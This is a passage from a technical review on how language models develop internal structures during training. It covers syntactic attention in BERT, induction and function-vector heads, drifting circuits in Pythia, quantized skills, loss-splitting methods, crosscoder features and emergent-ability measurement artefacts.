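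It is still too strong to call syntactic attention necessary for grammar as a whole, because the suppressed models scored 0.62 on BLiMP, well above guessing, and so had learned some grammar. Promoting the structure made little difference to BLiMP and did a lot of harm elsewhere, so a model evidently needs to use its attention for more than following grammatical relations.

### Competition with another strategy

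The permanently suppressed models also had a sudden drop in loss, but it came earlier in training than the ordinary model's. Chen and colleagues inferred that these models had found an alternative strategy that competes with syntactic attention.

The main evidence comes from removing the penalty at different times. Removing it early enough made the attachment score jump sooner and by more than in ordinary training. When the penalty was removed after the alternative strategy had formed, the usual jump never happened. Models could apparently go through either change, but not the syntactic one after the alternative one. Removing the penalty during the alternative change produced worse models on every measure than removing it before or after.

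Removing the penalty after 3,000 steps gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, slightly below that of ordinary training. The researchers chose this schedule because of its loss at that step, which biases the comparison in its favour. By step 300,000 the difference had disappeared, so early suppression may speed up learning a little but doesn't seem to produce a better model. Chen and colleagues suggest that early suppression helps because syntactic attention is a simple strategy that models adopt too readily, before they have learned other useful patterns.

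To identify the alternative strategy, Chen and colleagues hid one token in extracts of various lengths. The suppressed models improved on the longest extracts first and on shorter ones later. Their attention also depended less on how close a word was. The researchers concluded that these models rely on the meaning of distant words more than on local grammar.

### Can a penalty on attention isolate one structure?

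The penalty itself pushes attention away from nearby words, because grammatically related words are often adjacent. This weakens the evidence about distance. For nouns that modify other nouns, as in "bird nest", Clark and colleagues' best head was right 70.4% of the time, while always choosing the next word was right 70.2% of the time. They also found nine heads that give more than half of their attention to the previous or the next token. The penalty affects such heads whenever the adjacent word is a parent or a child, even if the heads have nothing to do with grammar.

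To separate the two effects, researchers could penalise attention between syntactically unrelated words that are equally close together, and see whether BLiMP scores fall as much. If the scores did, the original experiment would have shown the importance of local attention in general, which includes more than syntactic attention.

The penalty may also remove too little. One word can influence another through a third word, without any head attending directly from one to the other. A word can also have a large influence despite a small attention weight if the value that the head copies is large. Suppressed models may therefore have lost the measured attention pattern but kept some of its function, which would help explain why they still did better than guessing.

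Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may affect something closely associated with syntactic attention rather than the structure itself. They reply that BLiMP scores always rose after the attachment score jumped, even when they changed the timing of the jump. This is better evidence than the order of events in ordinary training, because they controlled the timing. But it would not show which of two structures mattered if both formed together.

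### Later experiments

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied a similar penalty to a two-layer version of GPT-2, which, unlike BERT, predicts the next token. Without the penalty, the attachment score rose abruptly between 16 and 64 million tokens. With λ = 0.001 it rose briefly and then declined to almost zero, and with λ = 0.01 it hardly rose. From the point in training where the jump normally occurs, stronger penalties gave lower BLiMP scores, so the link between the penalty and grammar is not limited to BERT.

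Aoyama and Wilcox mainly studied how well a model's predictions match the time people take to read each word. The match improves early in training and typically gets worse after the attention heads specialise. At the end of training, models with the syntactic penalty generally matched human reading times better than ordinary models did. Switching off single heads in ordinary models did not reliably improve the match. They concluded that this specialisation alters what a model learns afterwards, but noted that their penalties may not have suppressed it completely.

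Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a comparable experiment on induction heads without intervening on attention. They trained a one-billion-parameter model and excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of all tokens. Wang and Murfet similarly gave induction tokens zero weight, but in a much smaller experiment.

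Şahin and colleagues also ran the kind of control that the syntactic penalty needs. At step 5,000, their model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A third model, which ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, scored 93.5%. The drop in copying therefore came from the choice of tokens to ignore. Only one head in their model ever passed a strict test for matching repeated sequences, and it developed gradually. In the ordinary model, 12 heads passed.

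The model could still learn from examples in its context when the answer was not there to copy. For example, a prompt might list countries with their capitals and end with a new country. The model averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers excluded examples that shared the right answer, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time. The main comparison uses one seed, but two further runs and a larger model showed similar trends.

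Şahin and colleagues repeated Olsson and colleagues' measurement of in-context learning on tokens that copying could not predict, and the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared. The induction phase change is therefore mostly a change in copying.

Copying doesn't depend on having many induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate built-in component for copying. In a test on 128-token sequences, these models copied better than ordinary ones, even though they had four induction heads and the ordinary ones had 13 to 15.

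### A route or an ability

Syntactic attention appears at a fairly clear point in training, and suppressing it has effects that last for hundreds of thousands of steps. Both are reasons to think that it is more than a pattern observers read into the network. The experiment also comes closer than most to showing that a stage of training matters for one particular ability, since GLUE scores recovered but BLiMP scores did not.

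But the permanently suppressed models had missed the stage and were also still under the penalty when the researchers tested them, so either could explain their poor grammar. The models that lost the penalty *after* the alternative strategy had formed are more informative, because they had also missed the stage but their attention was no longer restricted. Chen and colleagues report that the damage to these models was limited. The stage therefore looks more like one route to the abilities they tested than a requirement for them. Training these models for much longer would show whether their grammar catches up completely, and whether it does so without the attention pattern.

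The experiment gives little evidence about how many units there are. The jump in the attachment score covers many relations, and different heads specialise in different ones. The penalty applies to all the relations at once, so it can't show whether the head that finds objects depends on the head that finds determiners. Penalising one relation at a time would test this. If BLiMP scores fell only on sentences that involve the penalised relation, there would be good reason to count each specialised head as a separate unit, even though they all formed in the same stage.

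## Heads that change role and circuits that change heads

Counting each specialised head as a separate unit makes sense only if heads keep their specialities, and many don't. In the Pythia models, some induction heads later take on a different function. One well-studied circuit in these models keeps its function while some of its heads drop out and others take over. Whether a unit has lasted therefore depends on whether a researcher tracks the head or the function.

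### Heads that carry a task

Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model continues with "late", although the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites. Certain attention heads carry a summary of the task from the examples to the position where the model has to answer. The summary is a list of numbers called a function vector, and the heads are called function-vector heads. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes the main evidence for them, which is that inserting the function vector for opposites into a model's internal activity can make the model give opposites even if the prompt contains no examples of them.

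Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights), four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 (7 billion weights). They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they fed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured how strongly the head attended from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

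The function-vector score takes more steps. They ran the model on many prompts for one task and averaged the head's output. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "short" and the prompt no longer revealed the task. Finally, they pasted the head's average output into the model while it read the shuffled prompt:

function-vector score = P(right answer, with the average output pasted in) − P(right answer, without it).

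If pasting raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.12, the score on that prompt is 0.07. A head's overall score is its average over 37 tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt classed the top 2% of heads by induction score in each model as induction heads, and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. The scores were still related, since in most models function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and induction heads ranked about as high on function-vector score.

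Because of this relation, ablating the top induction heads can also remove some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads that were not among the top function-vector heads, and function-vector heads that were not among the top induction heads. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Ablating function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads had about as little effect as ablating random heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

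By contrast, the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, depended more on induction heads in all but the smaller models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns again in three newer models with up to about 3 billion weights. Researchers had been using the term "in-context learning" for two abilities that rely on different heads.

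### From induction to function vectors

Yin and Steinhardt computed induction and function-vector scores at eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function-vector scores rose gradually until the end of training.

Many of the final function-vector heads started as induction heads, with induction scores as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector head that became an induction head.

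Yin and Steinhardt suggest two explanations for why some heads change from induction heads to function-vector heads during training. The first is that induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism, and the more effective mechanism replaces it once it develops. This fits the one-way change, but it does not account for function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is that these heads perform both functions, and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided. Yin and Steinhardt doubt this because function-vector heads still mattered when the ablation left the top induction heads intact. This evidence is not decisive, since the ablation spared only the top 2%, and the function-vector heads it removed may still have done some induction.

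They proposed testing the first explanation by removing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still develop. Şahin and colleagues came close to this when they trained a model to ignore every token that an induction head could have predicted. Function-vector heads still formed, and the model still relied on them in tasks where it could not copy the answer. Function-vector heads therefore don't require the abrupt formation of induction heads, even if many heads go through it in ordinary training. A weaker version of the explanation remains possible, because some heads in this model still attended to earlier matches.

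The heads that changed function formed at the same time as the induction heads and behaved in the same way, so a classification by origin puts them in the same group. A classification by final function instead puts them with other function-vector heads, some of which have a different history. The malleus of the mammalian ear is a similar case. Biologists consider it homologous to a bone in the reptilian jaw joint, but they can't infer from this that it now helps an animal to hear. Similarly, predicting the effect of ablating a head requires knowing its present function.

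Even classifying heads by their final function may group different kinds together. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* examines three Pythia models and divides their function-vector heads into "writers" and "cancellers". If writers supply information about the task and cancellers counteract it, the name "function-vector head" covers components with opposite effects.

### Heads with a common ancestor

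Kapl and colleagues grew one of their models from four layers to 36 during training. At intervals, they copied a block of four layers from the middle of the network and inserted the copy, which then trained independently. Heads in different layers of this model can therefore be homologous in the full sense, because they descend from the same earlier head.

Kapl and colleagues traced the 12 strongest induction heads in the finished model back to only four heads in the original four layers. Ten of the 12 came from two of these ancestors, which were already strong induction heads before the first copying. The other two came from ancestors that showed little induction behaviour at first and developed it later.

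Common descent predicted a head's function well in this model, but a head could have a function that none of its ancestors had. It was a weaker predictor for function-vector heads, where six of the strongest 12 descended from two ancestors. The evidence also comes from a network built in an unusual way. In an ordinary model, heads in different layers start from separate random weights and have no common ancestor.

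### The indirect-object circuit

The natural next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object, so the model has to choose the name that occurs only once. Researchers first worked out the circuit that does this in GPT-2. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) then followed the circuit through the training of the Pythia models. The table shows the steps in the circuit's development.

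| Step | Heads | What they do in this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Induction heads and, in larger models, duplicate-token heads | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| 2 | S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") | Steer the name-mover heads away from "John" |
| 3 | Name-mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| 3 | Copy-suppression heads | Lower the probability of "John" |

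Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights during 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, a program estimated how much each connection mattered and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, when the models learned the task or just before.

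The heads in the circuit then changed. In the model with 160 million weights, a head labelled (4,6) became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model continued to perform the task. Thirty billion tokens is about step 14,000, shortly before function-vector heads appear in Pythia models, but the two changes may be unrelated.

Tigges and colleagues saw a clearer exchange between successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Towards the end of training, the main successor head lost this behaviour while another head became better at it.

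### Testing whether the algorithm stayed the same

The model could have continued to name the right person by switching to a different algorithm. To check this, Tigges and colleagues calculated a ratio for each step of the circuit:

share explained = effect of changing the heads with the expected function / effect of changing all heads that could contribute to the step.

They identified the relevant heads again at every checkpoint, so the share would stay high if new heads took over the old functions but fall if the model began to use an unfamiliar method. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, the share stayed fairly level once the circuit had formed. It was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step.

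This is good evidence that the outline of the algorithm persisted, but weaker evidence about the details, since a share just above 50% leaves nearly half of the effect unexplained. A head could also begin to find the right name in a new way and still count as a name mover. Tigges and colleagues used 70 example sentences, one family of models and a task that small models can learn. They expect harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

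They did not establish how one head takes over from another. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) lists "backup name mover heads" among the parts of the original circuit, which perform the name movers' function if the name movers are ablated. If Pythia models have similar backups, a name mover could stop performing its function with little effect on the loss, so training would do little to preserve that function.

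The number of heads doesn't reliably identify the circuit either. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that could transfer an answer from one prompt to another. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from a second prompt that had a different right answer, and checked whether the model then preferred the second answer. Five models with the same design and training recipe but different seeds all performed the original task almost perfectly, but some needed two heads and others three for the transfer to succeed more than 95% of the time.

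In one model, the number of heads needed to reach a 95% success rate went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training. The threshold could explain this change without any head joining or leaving the circuit. If the success rate of the best pair falls from 95.1% to 94.9%, the required number goes up although the network has barely changed. With a threshold of 90%, all five models needed two heads.

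### Drift within one network

The indirect-object circuit resembles developmental system drift, in which the genetic basis of a trait changes while the trait stays the same. Biologists have proposed two routes for this drift, and both have plausible counterparts here. Spare heads could make the loss of a name mover harmless, as in neutral drift. Alternatively, training could change a head because this improves some other prediction, and then strengthen a second head to restore performance on the original task, which would be closer to adaptive drift. Closely spaced checkpoints might distinguish the two routes, because only the second should make the model briefly worse at the task.

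Drift happens in separate lineages over many generations, as it did with the vulva of the two nematodes, whereas a circuit in training changes within one network that is already using it. The regrown lens in Spemann's amphibians is therefore a closer comparison. But those animals regrew a lens only after an experimenter removed the first one, and head (4,6) stopped being a name mover without any such intervention.

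The two cases also differ in what changed. In the nematodes, the process that builds the organ changed, while the organ stayed much the same. In the network, a working part of the finished circuit changed. The comparison with drift therefore depends on treating the algorithm as the character and the heads as its basis. If the heads are treated as the characters instead, one character lost its function and another gained it.

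Researchers could produce something closer to drift by further training two copies of a checkpoint that already contains the circuit, with the data in a different order for each. If the two networks ended up with different name movers but the same algorithm, they would have diverged from a common ancestor, as the nematodes did. The models that He and colleagues compared cannot show such divergence because they came from different seeds, so any similarity between their circuits is convergent.

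### In-context learning that appears and fades

In a third case, which combines the other two, a network drops one strategy and reuses part of its circuit for another. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads on a version of the task from their clamping experiments. The model sees two labelled handwritten characters, then labels a third that belongs to the same class as one of them. This time each of the 12,800 classes kept its label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the context or remember it.

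Singh and colleagues swapped the labels to find out which strategy the model used. If character X had label 24 in training and Y had label 25, they showed the model X with 25 and Y with 24, then asked for the label of X. The model would answer 25 if it was copying and 24 if it was relying on memory. It mostly copied early in training, but by the end it answered from memory.

The final strategy still used the context, because the model did well only when the right label appeared there. It still did well when that label was next to the wrong character. The model seemed to pick, from the labels in the context, the one it had learned to associate with the character it was asked to label.

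Both strategies use the induction heads in the second layer. In the copying strategy, heads in the first layer attend from each label to the character before it, as in an ordinary induction circuit. Later, they attend from each label to itself. The second-layer heads still select a label and copy it to the output, but they now select the one the model has memorized.

Singh and colleagues tested this by combining weights from different checkpoints. They put the second half of the final network into each earlier checkpoint. After the initial plateau, the combined networks behaved almost exactly like the originals, even while the model was copying. When they kept the first half fixed from a chosen checkpoint onwards, the model's behaviour hardly changed afterwards. The switch between strategies therefore came from the first half of the network.

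A head can change its function without much change in its own weights, because its function also depends on what earlier heads send it. A falling induction score in a function-vector head could therefore reflect changes in the head itself or in earlier layers, and Yin and Steinhardt's scores cannot distinguish the two. Putting a head's final weights into an earlier checkpoint, as Singh and colleagues did with half a network, would help separate these causes.

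### Why the temporary strategy forms at all

Singh and colleagues found that copying forms quickly partly because the slower memory strategy helps build the parts that copying needs. A network trained on data that only copying could solve stayed on a long plateau, but it learned to copy quickly when they gave it the second half of a network that had finished learning the memory strategy. Weights from a network that had never copied also worked, but only if they were taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into its training.

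They describe this mixture of cooperation and competition with a simple model. Using single numbers in place of their vectors, and leaving out constant factors, the loss is

loss = [(1 − *abc*)² + μ] × (1 − *dbc*)² + α*a*²*d*².

*a* stands for first-layer attention to the previous token and *d* for first-layer attention to the label itself, while *b* and *c* are the second-layer parts that both strategies need. If *a*, *b* and *c* are 1 and *d* is 0, the network copies and the loss is μ, which is set to 0.1. If *d* is 1 and *a* is 0, the network uses memory and the loss is 0. The last term penalises having both *a* and *d*. In the simulations, *d* consists of more numbers than *a* and takes longer to learn, so copying comes first and memory replaces it, while *b* and *c* remain in use.

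If μ is 0, the two strategies are equally good and copying never fades. This suggested that making copying more accurate in the real network might preserve it. In the original task, the context usually contained a different drawing of the character to be labelled. When Singh and colleagues used the same drawing, copying persisted.

The memory strategy can develop without copying, however. When first-layer heads were prevented from attending to the previous token, copying did not appear, but the memory strategy developed almost as usual.

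### Which unit the date belongs to

The second-layer heads in this network formed during one early phase change, and their weights changed little afterward. A researcher who identifies units by their weights would say that the heads persisted, while one who identifies units by strategy would say that a memory circuit replaced a copying circuit. Both could agree on when the heads formed, so the date cannot settle the disagreement.

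The indirect-object circuit's date of origin depends on how the circuit is defined. If it is a particular set of heads, the circuit containing (4,6) as a name mover ended at about 30 billion tokens. If it is an algorithm, it formed in the first few billion tokens and lasted until the end of training. The algorithm definition fits the stable performance better. It also agrees with the idea behind character identity mechanisms, that an organ is the same if the same thing keeps producing it. The training text is probably what keeps producing this circuit, because it continues to reward choosing the right name, whichever heads do it.

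A defender of the developmental criterion could treat every change of function as a new origin. An induction head that turns into a function-vector head would then count as two successive units. This is consistent, but researchers can date the new unit only by measuring its function. The function-vector score also rises over most of training, so they could not assign the unit's origin to a short stage.

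The first origin can also be hard to date. Şahin and colleagues supplied previous-token information from a partly trained model to the same model with its random starting weights. The highest induction score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads with the highest scores after this change were also among the strongest induction heads at the end of training. These heads therefore had a slight tendency towards their later function before training began.

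How a circuit is described affects how long the description stays true. In the Pythia model with 160 million weights, "head (4,6) copies the name" was true for less than a tenth of training, while "some heads copy the name that occurs only once" stayed true from the time the circuit formed.

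## Units that form without a visible stage

Researchers first noticed induction heads and grokking because a curve changed visibly during training. Many other units may form without changing any curve that researchers usually track. The developmental criterion would miss a unit that forms gradually, but a unit can also form abruptly without visibly affecting the overall loss.

### How sudden changes add up to a smooth curve

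Suppose a model needs five skills, each for a fifth of its training text. The loss on a skill's examples is 2 until the model learns the skill and 0 afterwards. The model learns each skill within a few steps, just before a different checkpoint.

| Loss at step | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
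| Skill C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The average falls in a straight line, although no skill improves gradually. It would fall the same way if the model improved at all five skills at a steady rate. Measuring more often would reveal five steps here, but with 1,000 skills each step would lower the average by only 0.002, which is easily lost in noise.

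Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, produced this effect in a real network. They trained it on 64 tasks, some more frequent than others. Each task was to determine whether two particular bits in a string differ. The loss on individual tasks collapsed at different times, and the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the fall for the median task.

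### Skills learned one at a time

As language models get larger, their average loss falls smoothly and predictably, yet some abilities seem to appear suddenly. To explain both facts, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces. They called these pieces quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and a model either has it or lacks it. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the share of examples that need the *k*th quantum follows a power law:

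share needing quantum *k* ∝ *k*^−(α + 1).

Adding up the shares of all the quanta that a model has not yet learned gives the loss it could still avoid:

avoidable loss after *n* quanta ∝ *n*^−α.

With α = 0.083, which fits most of the Pythia models, doubling the number of quanta removes only about 6% of the avoidable loss.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial problem with 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The network learned each task suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and its average loss also followed a power law.

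The pattern was less clear in language, where the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size but on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrowed terms from genetics to describe this, calling a token monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on many. They acknowledged that this reading assumes the quanta exist, and that it might be simpler to suppose that the underlying learning is smooth. Any smooth curve can be described as the sum of enough small jumps, so the hypothesis needs some other way to identify a quantum.

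Michaud and colleagues suggested using gradients to find these units. A token's gradient lists how the loss on that token would respond to a small change in each weight. If a model uses the same part of its network to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers computed gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, then sorted the tokens into 400 clusters. Many of the clusters made sense. In one, the model had to continue a numerical sequence.

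Cluster size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, and the researchers estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This mildly supports the power law, but it doesn't show whether the model learned each skill abruptly, because the method uses only one trained model. The researchers also chose the number of clusters, so that number can't be used to count units. They noted that a cluster gives examples of a skill but doesn't explain the mechanism behind it.

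### Defining a unit by how a network learns it

Minniti and colleagues made the link to training explicit by defining a function as basic "only if this model acquires it as one coordinated functional change". This is close to the constitutive claim, because an event in training determines what counts as one unit.

They also revised the order of learning. Frequency alone can't determine it, since a network may find it easier to learn *x*⁸ after it has learned to square numbers. They derived an approximate rule for the time a network needs to learn a quantum:

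time to learn ∝ difficulty, given what the network already knows / share of examples that need it.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) had found a related weakness in the original model, which usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with the number of training steps. The paper's alternative "Domino" model matches published results better on this point but also fails in some cases.

An experiment by Minniti and colleagues shows why a drop in the loss on one task need not correspond to one unit. They trained a network on 32 tasks, each of which combines a yes-or-no question specific to that task with one shared by all 32. The correct output is "no" only if the answer to both questions is "yes". A network that can answer only the task's own question can determine the output half of the time and has to guess otherwise, so its average uncertainty is half a bit. On the task they highlighted,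 the loss levelled off near this value, then dropped again when the network learned the shared question. A researcher who looked only at this task's loss would see two drops, but could not tell that the second came from a computation that the other tasks also use.

In another experiment, the same target functions seemed to divide into different quanta depending on the data. Some tasks were composites that could be built from simpler "parent" tasks. A network that saw both kinds about equally often learned the parents first and apparently reused them. When the composite tasks appeared five times as often as the parents, the network learned most of the composites first, apparently without using the parents. The two networks may compute the answers differently, so this result doesn't refute the definition. But Minniti and colleagues inferred these methods from loss curves, and confirming them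 would require looking inside the networks.

They came closer to this with a small transformer that turns numerals into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". From its checkpoints they recovered 13 candidate quanta, each tied to a layer, and used them to build a simplified model whose top prediction matched the transformer's 84.7% of the time. Three of the 13 formed almost entirely before the second saved checkpoint, so the researchers could not tell them apart by when they formed and instead used which predictions each one helped. They have not yet shown that disabling a candidate in the simplified model has the same effect as disabling something in the transformer, and they have not tried the method on ordinary text.

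### Splitting the loss by direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for abrupt changes without deciding in advance which skills to measure. A polygenic token may benefit from several changes at different times, and its loss curve blends them. The paper's method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), therefore tracks the loss on each token separately and also splits each token's loss changes by the direction in which the weights moved.

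The researchers first choose a set of directions, called a basis. A network with nine million weights can move in nine million independent directions, but most of the movement that matters happens in far fewer. At regular intervals in training, the researchers find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, excluding those already chosen. They later discard any direction along which movement raised the average loss, because the weights were probably swinging back and forth along it.

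They then calculate how much each direction contributed to the change in a token's loss between two checkpoints:

contribution of a direction ≈ slope of the token's loss along it × distance the weights moved along it,

plus a small correction for curvature. Suppose that the weights moved 0.2 along one direction, where the slope for some token was −0.5, and 0.1 along another, where the slope was +0.3. The contributions are −0.10 and +0.03. The token's loss falls by 0.07, and this total conceals the fact that one of the movements made the prediction worse.

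Adding up the contributions over training gives each token a curve for every direction. For each direction, the researchers drop the tokens whose loss rose along it, on average nearly half of them, and then use a standard algorithm to group the remaining curves by shape. Because they cluster each direction separately, a token can belong to several clusters.

POLCA was tested on a three-layer transformer that adds three-digit numbers. The network was known to need a skill for each digit of the answer and another for carrying. Ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits but did not reveal carrying. The table shows the highest share of carrying tokens in any cluster and the number of clusters that had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

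| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carrying tokens | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each token | 51.4% | 0% |
| Split by individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

POLCA therefore detects the skill of carrying, which isn't visible in the network's loss curves. The figure of 35.5% calls for more caution. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the step where a curve bends most sharply, using the same formula as the study of syntactic attention in BERT. Every curve has such a step, even if it bends only gently. The low figure for random directions suggests that the measure isn't just picking up noise. However, the measure shows only when clusters changed, not how abruptly.

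For English, they trained a transformer with 40 million weights on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster that they could describe with one or two parts of speech. One cluster involved predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases in lists. Clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed breakthroughs only very early in training, in the simple skill of completing nouns of several tokens.

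### From examples to weights

A POLCA cluster is a group of examples, like the groups of tokens that Gordon and colleagues found with susceptibilities. Kangaslahti and colleagues hope that the directions will also show where in the weights a breakthrough takes place. But a direction can involve every weight in the network, and they warn that one direction may combine several concepts. A random direction can also produce a cluster in which 90% of the tokens involve carrying, so a direction that reveals carrying is only weak evidence that the carrying mechanism lies along it.

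Researchers could test this by taking the network just after the breakthrough and reversing its movement along that direction. If the network then failed only at sums with carries, carrying would depend on something in that direction, though researchers would still have to find out which components are responsible. To test whether the breakthrough matters as an event, they could also leave sums with carries out of the training data during that period only, then restore them and see whether the network later learns to carry in the same way.

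### Many features with one date

Crosscoders start from the network's internal activity instead of its loss. Like sparse autoencoders, they break this activity into features, such as one that is active on plural nouns. A crosscoder uses one list of features for many checkpoints:

activity at checkpoint *t* ≈ sum over features of (how active the feature is on this token × the feature's vector at *t*), plus a constant.

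A penalty shrinks a feature's vector at checkpoints where the feature isn't needed, so the length of the vector shows when the feature is present.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. To check that vector length is a good guide, they trained simple classifiers to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with vector length.

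Some features were present in the random starting weights and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before then, the models mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. The date is imprecise because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000. Still, a very large number of features began to form in the same period, so knowing that a feature began then does almost nothing to distinguish it from the rest. The dates also can't show how many features there are, because the researchers set that number, which was 98,304 in the largest crosscoder.

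Ge and colleagues asked whether features appear abruptly enough to be the elementary parts of phase changes. Some did, but others took a long time to reach full strength. Features are part of what a network represents, not the machinery that produces it, so they aren't quite units of computation. But the network does rely on them, since removing a few dozen was enough to disrupt performance on tasks such as matching verbs to their subjects. If some of those features form gradually, a search for abrupt changes will miss parts that affect performance.

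Induction presents the opposite problem, since one kind of structure forms at many different points in training. Induction heads appear at about step 1,000 in Pythia models, but in the larger of Ge and colleagues' models, the features that respond to repeated pairs of tokens mostly appear between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Most features lasted once they formed. They were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. By comparison, a feature that formed at step 1,000 and never disappeared would be present at 66%. Their importance was less stable. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", three features each contributed most to the right verb form at different points in training, much as heads replace one another in the indirect-object circuit.

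Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured this kind of change by estimating each feature's effect at each checkpoint. They compared three checkpoints of a Pythia model with a billion parameters. A feature that detects "man" had 52% of its total effect on agreement at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. Knowing only when the feature formed would not have revealed the drop at 4 billion tokens.

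### Jumps made by the measurement

Some apparent stages may not exist at all. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers can create a jump by choosing a harsh scoring rule. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, and the digits are independent, then

P(all *L* digits right) = *p*^*L*.

Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the other digits, and *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. The average number of correct digits rises from 2.5 to 3.5 to 4.5, while the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When the true share is 3%, a test with only 20 questions would give a score of zero about half the time, which makes the later rise look even more sudden.

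Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic, where the jumps disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also produced artificial jumps in image networks by counting only the images reconstructed to within a fixed error.

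Their evidence compares models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model. The time axis can also mislead. A change that lasts from step 1,000 to step 10,000 looks like a jump on a linear chart of Pythia's training, where it takes up 6% of the axis, but like a slope on a logarithmic chart that starts at step 1, where it takes up about a fifth.

Some jumps still appear under better measurements, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that every jump is an illusion. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams by the probability of the right answer, and found that performance still began to improve only after the model's overall loss had fallen below a certain level. This shows that improvement starts late, but not that it is fast. *Evidence of Phase Transitions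 in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together. That makes a scoring artefact less likely, but a change that affects so much at once is hard to attribute to one part of a network.

### Evidence from attention patterns

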